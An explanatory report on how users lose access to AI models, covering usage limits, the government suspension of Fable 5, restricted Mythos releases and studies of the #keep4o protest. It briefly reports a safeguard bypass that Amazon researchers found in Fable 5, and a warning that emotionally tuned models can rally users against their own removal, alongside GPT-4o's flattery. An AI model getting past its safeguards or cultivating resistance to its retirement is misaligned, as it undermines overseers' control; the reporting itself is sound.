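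A promise to preserve a model's weights is easy for a developer to keep, because storing weights costs very little compared with running them. Preserving them prevents permanent loss, so every other remedy remains possible later. Preservation alone gives users and researchers nothing they can use today, and Anthropic has set no date for making its past models public again.

The exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired from general API use on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. Opus 3 was nearly two years old by then and had a devoted following. If Anthropic can afford this for a large model with few users, cost is probably not what prevents it from offering limited access to other retired models, though the total cost would grow with each one.

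## Usage limits, prices and restricted releases

Many people may be unable to use a model that its developer still offers. They may have used up their allowance, have a subscription that doesn't include the model, or not be on the developer's list of approved customers.

### Why flat subscriptions lead to limits

Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, while every answer costs the developer money. That matters little when people type their questions by hand, but a coding agent can work unattended day and night.

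Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them each use $8 worth of computing, and the other five run agents that each use $400 worth. The company takes in $2,000 and spends $2,760, so it loses $760 even though it makes money on 95% of its customers. If it caps each person's use at $100 worth, it makes $740 instead. It could instead raise the price to $28, but some of the light users would leave, and the remaining customers would cost more on average.

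Real heavy users can cost much more than that. In July 2025, Anthropic said that one customer on a $200 plan had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage", in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025). If Anthropic measured the usage at its API prices, its own costs were probably lower.

Developers also run short of chips, which extra revenue can't fix overnight. A week after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Altman said that OpenAI's API traffic had doubled in 48 hours and that "we're out of GPUs", according to Futurism. Developers ration their models in several ways:

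- Message caps and five-hour limits stop one person from taking up too much capacity at once.
- Weekly limits hold down the total cost of people who use their full allowance around the clock.
- Credits let users carry on after reaching a limit, usually at API prices.
- Queues make some requests wait. OpenAI sells priority processing to API customers who can't.
- Tiers reserve larger allowances or better models for people with more expensive subscriptions.

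The type of usage limit can suggest why a company imposed it. Anthropic used to reduce Claude Code allowances at peak hours, by up to half according to VibeCodeHQ (2026), a site for programmers. This suggests a shortage of chips, because a company worried only about its total costs would have no reason to treat busy hours differently. A weekly limit could result from either a chip shortage or concern about costs.

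### Anthropic's weekly limits

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its existing five-hour limits. It estimated how long most subscribers could use Claude Code each week, according to VentureBeat and Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps*.

| Monthly price | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4, the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (Pro) | 40–80 hours | None listed |
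| $100 (Max) | 140–280 hours | 15–35 hours |
| $200 (Max) | 240–480 hours | 24–40 hours |

A week has 168 hours, so a subscriber could use 480 hours only by running about three copies of the program at once. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and blamed people who ran Claude continuously, shared accounts or resold access. Many users complained that Anthropic was punishing customers who had done none of this. The 5% estimate reflected how people used Claude at the time, and more of them have since started using agents.

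Anthropic relaxed its limits when it got more chips. In May 2026, it announced a deal with SpaceX for more than 220,000 GPUs. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max. A week later, it temporarily raised weekly limits by 50%. This is good evidence that scarce compute had kept the limits low. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to push people towards more expensive plans, new chips would have given it no reason to raise the limits.

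### Fable 5 moves to credits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to let paying subscribers use the model at no extra charge until 22 June. After that they would need credits, according to ForkLog. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* attributed the plan to limited capacity. The US government's order interrupted this period after three days. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then extended the offer several times.

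From 20 July, Max and premium Team plans permanently included Fable 5, still for up to half of a customer's allowance. Customers on Pro and standard Team plans had to buy credits to use it, though Anthropic gave them a one-time credit of $100. Weekly limits also fell by 33% that day because a 50% bonus ended. For example, a Max subscriber with a normal allowance of 100 units went from 150 units, with up to 75 for Fable, to 100, with up to 50 for Fable.

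At Fable 5's API prices, a long coding session that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $25 before any discount for repeated text, so the $100 credit covers only four such sessions.

Anthropic originally planned to make all subscribers pay for Fable with credits. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made this plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* also described competition as the likely reason, and put Sol's cost at a third of Fable's for similar performance. Sol became generally available on 9 July, nine days before Willison reported the change of plan.

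If they are right, competition improved access, but only for people paying at least $100 a month. Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage and said it was investing in more capacity. Willison wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training to free enough chips. That would be the opposite of what Gan's model predicts for labs under competitive pressure.

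Much the same rules still apply to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, apart from temporary launch offers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers pay for Fable with credits and free users can't access it.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but at first gave it only to selected organisations in Daybreak Access, its cybersecurity programme. ChatGPT subscribers and API developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Many subscribers had expected immediate access. The Verge's *Sam Altman apologizes for ‘messy’ GPT-6 Astra rollout* reported that Altman apologised within hours for a "messy" rollout. By the following week, Astra was available in the API, Codex and ChatGPT's Work section.

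Safety partly explains the limits on access to Astra, because OpenAI kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It is a weaker explanation for making ordinary subscribers wait a few days, since defenders can do little with such a short head start. OpenAI may have needed to add users gradually to avoid overloading its servers, but there is little direct evidence of that.

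Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had cost $5 and $30. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* argues that the model is good value because it finishes tasks with fewer tokens and retries. Astra would need to write 40% fewer tokens than Sol to match its cost on a task where output makes up most of the bill.

### Cheaper answers, more expensive top models

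Other changes have widened access. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering free users unlimited text chats with a small model. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in its family, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). This continues the steep fall Morningstar calculated in the price of a given level of performance.

But customers don't always save money by moving to the newest version. The blogger ndurner noted in *GPT 5.6 release* that Sol cost the same per token as GPT-5.5, and that the small Luna cost more than GPT-5.4 mini. Terra and Luna also did worse than GPT-5.5 on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A business that needs reliable facts might therefore not consider the half-price Terra an equal replacement for GPT-5.5.

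Last year's level of performance now costs much less, while the best model available often costs more. Both trends fit a market in which developers compete on price for routine work and charge extra for abilities their rivals don't yet offer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

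Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans lost access because of the government's order, even though the order didn't require that. Less powerful Claude models remained available.

The government acted on national security grounds after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could do the same. Anthropic had made this concern more plausible by calling the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press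 release", a government will eventually believe you.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave no access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws. The Amazon report also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce that demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If so, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and suspending Fable 5 did little to stop them. The company also warned that the government would halt nearly all frontier model releases if it applied the same standard to everyone.

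Those test results come from Anthropic, which has a great deal to lose. Anthropic also acknowledged that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which gives the government a reason to worry about more than one narrow bypass. Anthropic didn't object to government control in principle, but it wanted the power set out in law, with a transparent process based on technical facts. The letter it received gave no specific details of the danger.

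Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way. The request to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes a political motive less likely, because it shows that officials were worried about OpenAI's models too.

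On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards with and without the filter Anthropic added against the reported bypass, and judged both versions extraordinarily strong. The filter also blocks additional harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the dispute still inconveniences programmers.

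The settlement also gave the government more influence over later releases. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models with new abilities relevant to national security, and computing power to test them. Bove noted that Anthropic had a commercial reason to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would worry about a company whose models the government might switch off.

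### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. According to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. A staggered release would let intelligence agencies look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

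OpenAI opened the preview the next day to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI objected publicly that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

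OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and an executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. But the government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw a product, and OpenAI may have agreed partly to avoid an order itself. The Information reported that Altman told staff the limited preview was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible.

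OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for a phased release. GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the critical threshold for hacking in its tests, but the company said that tests can't capture every way people might use a model. OpenAI had still planned a broader launch than the one it carried out, so the request best explains why the first group was so small.

### Mythos and its approved users

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos before the government intervened. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. In June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with strong filters, but Mythos 5 remained restricted. In September, only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,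 cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Scarce compute is a poor explanation for restricting Mythos 5. Mythos 5 shares an underlying model with Fable 5 and costs the same per token, so the two should need about the same amount of computing per answer. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but held back Mythos 5, and the main difference between them was their safeguards. Cost is a more plausible motive for restricting Mythos Preview in April, because it was more than twice as expensive.

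Altman dismissed Anthropic's caution as "fear-based marketing". Within days, OpenAI put its own GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top of a three-level access system, The Machine Herald (2026) reported. The public gets a model with standard restrictions, people doing defensive work can apply for looser filters, and a smaller group gets the specialised model. The decision suggests that OpenAI saw a risk too, though it doesn't rule out that Anthropic also wanted publicity.

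### Why defenders might need a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* supports this kind of release with a game between three players: a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab decides when the defender and the attacker each get its new model. The attacker has to find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and send it out, and then wait for people to install it.

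In the game, each round lasts a week, and a player who attempts a step has some chance of completing it that week. If the chance is 25%, the step takes four weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances for several models. The table shows the average times for a single flaw, calculated from their figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready to strike | Defender sends out a fix |
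|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender gets it, the fix comes first, though some users remain at risk for about nine more weeks until everyone has installed it. The defender therefore benefits from having a better model than the attacker, and gains little when both improve together.

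In the full game with two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks. It makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than releasing the model to everyone would. The researchers varied their estimates at random for four pairs of successive models, and giving some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials.

Mozilla's experience suggests that early access can help. Before the public could use Mythos Preview, Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

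#### How well the assumptions hold

The figure of 24 weeks is much less certain than the case for having some head start. A panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated the chances of success from benchmark results. The researchers also had no data on what a week's delay costs a lab, so they chose a value for which a limited head start was best. A higher cost would shorten the best head start, and with only one flaw it falls to 12 weeks.

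The game also includes only one lab, whereas in reality attackers can catch up when a rival releases a similar model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, and Sol became public in July, no more than 14 weeks after Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview. Sol's safeguards may keep attackers from using those abilities fully, but a lab can't count on a 24-week lead when its rivals are this close. Competition can weaken the protection even if the first lab waits as long as it should.

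The game also has a single defender, who represents everyone with software to protect. Real programmes choose which defenders to help.

### Who benefits from a restricted release

A hospital that runs widely used software can benefit even if only its suppliers have early access, because they can find and fix the flaws. Giving the model first to the makers of browsers and operating systems protects the most people. But a small company that wrote its own software gets no such help, and it will face better-equipped attackers once the model becomes public. Independent researchers and foreign organisations are also easy to leave out. When the government first allowed Mythos 5 to return, it approved only American companies and agencies.

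Restricting a model can also benefit its developer. The developer's staff can use the model before any customer does, as OpenAI's engineers did with Astra for weeks. This advantage grows when a company holds models back for longer, as Anthropic has done since its November pause. David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear to obtain rules that suited it. Anthropic is now writing a shared standard for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. If regulators adopt it, smaller competitors will have to follow a rule that large companies shaped.

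Anthropic also gave up sales by holding back Mythos, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the restriction. It has invited other developers to join the work on the standard, and plans to offer Mythos to some biology researchers and through a trusted-access programme. It would be fairer to decide access by what applicants do, and whether they can prove it, than to use a list of large partners. But checking applicants would take more staff, and some attackers would get through.

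The cases differ in both their likeliest cause and the strength of the evidence for it.

| Case | Likeliest cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weekly limits, August 2025 | Scarce compute and the cost of heavy users | Strong: Anthropic gave both reasons, and relaxed its limits when it got more chips |
| Plan to charge all subscribers credits for Fable 5 | Scarce compute | Moderate: Anthropic admitted trouble meeting demand, but credits also raise revenue |
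| Fable 5 stays in plans costing $100 or more | Commercial pressure | Moderate: the change closely followed GPT-5.6 Sol's release, but no internal documents confirm the link |
| Unlimited text chats for free ChatGPT users | Commercial pressure, helped by a cheaper model | Weak: it fits competition for users, but OpenAI cites its mission |
| GPT-6 Astra goes to selected customers first | Safety, perhaps with scarce compute | Moderate for the limits on hacking, weak for subscribers' short wait |
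| Suspension of Fable 5 | Government order | Very strong: a dated order came first, and access returned when the government lifted it |
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | Government request | Strong: OpenAI said so and objected to the process |
| Mythos 5 for vetted organisations only | Safety | Fairly strong: Fable 5 has the same underlying model and price, but stronger safeguards |

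## How users judge the loss of a model

Most research on how users react to losing a model concerns OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. People who wanted the model back organised on X under the hashtag #keep4o. A petition to keep it drew more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. Some users in China, who reach ChatGPT through VPNs, reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank.

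### The first protest

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read all the posts and found that about 13% expressed dependence on GPT-4o as a tool, about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and about 6% expressed both.

Some users had built their work around GPT-4o. One called it a creative partner and said losing it without notice was a huge blow to business. But only 3.7% of posts mentioned productivity or automating tasks. The 13% figure for posts about work is probably too high, because most of those posts seem to come from a category for people who said the model made them feel valued or understood.

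Users who were attached to GPT-4o often saw it as an individual. One had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that it was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Lai argues that such users had little option but to protest, because they didn't believe they could move their companion to another company's app.

#### Lost choice and the language of rights

Lai suspected that losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into a public protest about rights. To test this, Lai used software to search the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option", and for words about rights, such as "democracy". Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% used words about rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest.

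Dividing the first figure by the second gives a risk ratio of about 1.85, which means that posts about lost choice mentioned rights nearly twice as often as posts in the other group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.28 to 2.68. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the whole interval is above 1, the ratio if both groups mentioned rights equally often.

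For the language of grief and friendship, the ratio was 1.44, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.28. Because that interval includes 1, Lai concluded that lost choice was linked to talk of rights but not to talk of grief. However, the intervals for rights and grief overlap so much that the data don't clearly show that the links differ.

The most striking result, and also the weakest, is that 51.6% of posts with coercive wording such as "forced" used the language of rights. That is only 16 of 31 posts. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts in the study, so a few very active people could have produced much of this result. Some phrases may also have counted as both coercive wording and rights language, because Lai's examples of coercive wording include "removed without consent" and the example words for rights include "consent". Lai treats the result as only suggestive.

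The software also missed about nine in ten of the posts that the researchers marked as mentioning lost choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the researchers marked about 45% of all posts this way, including some that only hinted at lost choice. That share is well above the 27% that expressed attachment, and it is better evidence that choice mattered to the protesters than the risk ratio is. One protester wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

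#### Japanese and English posts

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, sorted 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found emotional attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. The English posts more often contained jokes, insults or criticism of how OpenAI ran its service.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users are more likely to define themselves through their relationships. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but culture isn't the only possible explanation. More than 90% of the posts came from X, where the Japanese and English speakers who discuss ChatGPT may also differ in age or in how they use the chatbot. Naito sorted the posts with GPT-5 as a second coder and settled the 27 cases where they disagreed.

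### Eight months of protest

The protest continued after paying users got GPT-4o back. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Activity was highest around the model's second removal from ChatGPT, in February. About 57,400 of the posts had enough content to classify.

The most common theme, in 15.3% of those posts, was how OpenAI had responded and whether users could still trust it. People's own experiences with GPT-4o came next, at 14.9%. Only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Someone who had happily switched had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the low share doesn't mean that few people left.

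About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and many gave two. Of these posts, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 11% cited personal help or a history of working together.

Nearly half of the posts made a demand. Some asked only for access to GPT-4o, but three times as many made only other demands.

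| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanation, disclosure or other accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to interference with the model's behaviour, including routing | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they get | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted or delusional | 13% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
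| A fairer transition, with enough notice and a suitable replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, for example by releasing the weights | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

These percentages are less certain than they look, because GPT-4o mini did most of the sorting. Wu has so far checked only the reasons, not the themes or demands, using a sample of 200 posts that five AI models and one person sorted separately. For the six main reasons, agreement between the person and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, which is moderate to good on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wu is an independent researcher who argues that users should have a formal role in decisions about models, a conclusion that favours the protesters.

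Both studies found anger about who controls the choice of model, as well as about GPT-4o's removal. The posts in Lai's study come from the days around the launch of GPT-5, when a router replaced the model menu, and one user complained of "a single forced funnel". Lai's study ended before September 2025, when OpenAI began switching sensitive conversations to other models, but Wu's study covers that period. The switch could happen mid-conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. The 21% who opposed interference included people angry about this switching and people who disliked stricter safety responses, so the figure doesn't measure anger at routing alone. In 39% of those posts, users also said the substitute was inadequate.

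### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters described GPT-4o's successors as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that complaint by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, a small reasoning model. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult scenarios on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. In each, an imaginary user sent the same ten messages whatever the model replied. Each model went through every scenario five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10.

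| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy and boundaries were small enough to be chance. The newer models were better at recognising danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional.

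Some individual scenarios showed much larger differences. When an imaginary 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o averaged 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini averaged 7.64. Each of these averages comes from just five runs.

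Keeman and Keeman's experiment can't establish their conclusion that users misdiagnosed what had changed. They instructed every model to be warm, which could hide a difference in how warm the models are without that instruction. The empathy scores were also so close to the maximum that one model could hardly score much higher than another. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the models that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers, and the version of GPT-4o in the API may have differed from the one in ChatGPT. No human rated the replies, and the first author's company owns the scoring software.

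The experiment also left out much of what users complained about, such as creativity. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth, so the protesters probably noticed a real difference in style.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that people grew attached to GPT-4o because its replies were uneven, and users remember a few outstanding replies and forget the mediocre ones. Their own data barely support this. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, but o4-mini's varied most, and it never had a comparable following. They attribute this to far fewer people chatting with o4-mini, which may be true but is hard to test.

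The result on recognising crises is harder to dismiss, because an instruction to be warm is unlikely to have made GPT-4o miss signs of danger. Human experts would still need to confirm the scores.

### The safety case for retiring GPT-4o

If GPT-4o did miss crises more often, OpenAI had a good reason to replace it, however much some users loved it. The April 2025 update had already shown how much the model could flatter people, and OpenAI believed that users were less likely to become emotionally reliant on GPT-5 in unhealthy ways. By November 2025, the company was also facing lawsuits over suicides, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed these lawsuits together with GPT-4o's fate. Repeated allegations that a model contributed to a death give a company a moral and a financial reason to act, even though a lawsuit doesn't prove them.

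Some critics see users' attachment to a model as a safety problem in itself. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its removal. The model doesn't need to intend this, because if users fight hardest for the models that please them most, those models will tend to stay in service longer, even if they have dangerous faults. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and publicly hoped it would die soon.

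Naito also argues that changing a model for safety reasons gets harder as more people become attached to it, and that a company may keep a flawed model running to avoid a backlash. OpenAI's quick reversal in August 2025 is consistent with this. Naito's remedies include gradual rollouts and a short period in which users can choose between the old model and the new one.

But attachment to a model doesn't prove that the model is harmful. One user in Lai's study credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. Such accounts can't show that the model was good for people in general, but they are a reason not to assume it was bad for everyone who loved it. Removing a model can also cause distress. Keeman and Keeman cite research on Replika, a companion app whose users reported feelings of loss and betrayal after an update abruptly changed its behaviour.

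### The users' reply

Many protesters objected to how OpenAI had treated them as well as to its decision to retire GPT-4o. Those who demanded accountability wanted remedies such as adequate notice, an explanation or an acknowledgement of harm. Among posts that demanded a fairer transition, 44% appealed to users' rights and 48% said the replacement wasn't good enough. A safety reason for retiring the model doesn't answer these complaints, because OpenAI could have retired it for safety and still given users more notice.

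This is a strong objection to what OpenAI did. If the company was worried about emotional reliance, the people it most wanted to protect were also the most likely to suffer from a sudden removal. Longer notice and help with the change would have served them better. An emergency can justify immediate action, as when OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days. But the company kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for six months after restoring it, so it is hard to see why it could give only two weeks' final notice.

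Safety doesn't usually require secrecy either. OpenAI could have shown a notice whenever it switched a conversation to another model, as Anthropic does when Fable's filters send a request to a weaker one. A notice might upset someone already in distress, but so might an unexplained change in how the chatbot talks.

Users also resented the company's tone. During the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which must have seemed callous to people who thought of the model as a friend. The demand to stop portraying users as addicted or delusional also has some merit, since a person can be attached to a chatbot without being ill.

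The protesters' position is weaker where they object both to removing the model and to switching conversations to another one. A longer notice period leaves some vulnerable people talking to a model that may miss a crisis. OpenAI could reduce that risk by sending only those people's conversations to a safer model, but this practice angered many of the people who wanted GPT-4o kept. If a company can neither withdraw the model nor intervene in dangerous conversations, it has few ways to protect those users.

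Later removals have also upset people. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some users said its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). GPT-4o's unusual capacity for flattery therefore can't be the only reason people resist losing a model.

### What business customers complain about

Businesses are more likely to complain about the work of moving to a new model. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% described it as almost effortless.

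Of the companies that changed models, 45% either found that the new model did worse and had to rework their software, or went back to the old model. These companies were about a fifth of everyone surveyed. A company can go back only while the developer still offers the old model, so an early retirement date makes a failed change more expensive.

These problems arise because engineers adapt their instructions, tools and tests to one model's behavior. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that a new model may just behave differently, and that executives are often wrong to assume a newer model is better. PayPal has reduced its use of fine-tuning, partly because it has to repeat the work for every new model.

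Frequent releases add to the cost. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) noted that a company can spend millions of dollars on a model that is outdated by the end of the quarter. In the first three days of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released new models. Zhen Lu, head of the AI start-up Runpod, said that customers were suffering from model fatigue, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Ahmed Abbasi, a business professor at the University of Notre Dame, said that developers were competing for a share of customers' budgets and wanted to show that they were innovating as fast as their rivals. Sam Altman agreed that everyone was speeding up, but attributed the launches partly to people returning from their summer holidays.

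Many software teams nevertheless adopt new models eagerly. Vercel, whose AI Gateway lets developers switch between companies' models, estimates that a model has a "half-life" of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*. More than half of its language-model requests go to models less than two months old. Within a month of a model's peak, three-quarters of the teams using it have moved to another, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. But as Clubic points out, Vercel's figures cover only users of a tool designed to make switching easy.

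The two sets of results are compatible because switching models is much riskier in some kinds of work than in others. Sudhanshu Bist, a vice president at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told VentureBeat that he would let a small model finish a coding exercise that a larger one had started, but would probably keep the existing model in a system that customers rely on.

Businesses and the GPT-4o protesters thus want some of the same things, above all control over when they change models. Businesses that use the API already have more of this control because they get fixed versions and longer notice of retirements. Users have to switch only when a developer retires their model, so fast releases do much less harm when older models remain available.

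### How far the protesters represent other users

Protest posts can't show what share of ChatGPT's users miss a model. For a service with 500 million users, the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study would be about one user in 80,000. By OpenAI's count, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day in January 2026, and even among them the protesters would be only about one in 80.

Most dissatisfied customers never post about it, so small numbers don't prove that few people cared. The larger problem is that both Lai and Wu searched for a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o, which people who preferred GPT-5 or noticed no difference had no reason to use. Naito searched for a model's name, which captures a wider range of opinion, but still only from people who felt strongly enough to write.

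In Lai's study, 33% of posts treated GPT-4o as more than a tool. National Herald reported this as more than a third of users, but the share of users could be different because ten accounts wrote more than a quarter of the posts.

The posts are better evidence of what can go wrong when a company removes a model. They describe interrupted work, grief and a loss of trust, which OpenAI might not find by comparing average benchmark scores. Even a rare harm can affect many people when a service is this large.

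None of these studies asked users to rank quality, stability, choice and price. A survey of randomly selected users could do so, for example by asking whether they would accept a slightly weaker model that was guaranteed not to change for a year. It would need to report results for free users, subscribers and businesses separately, since free users have no subscription to cancel and businesses may have software to rewrite.

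Usage data only partly shows how people judge the loss of a model. Before GPT-5's router, fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, which suggests that most people make little use of the model menu. They may still care about changes, because someone who never opens the menu depends entirely on the company to keep the default model good.
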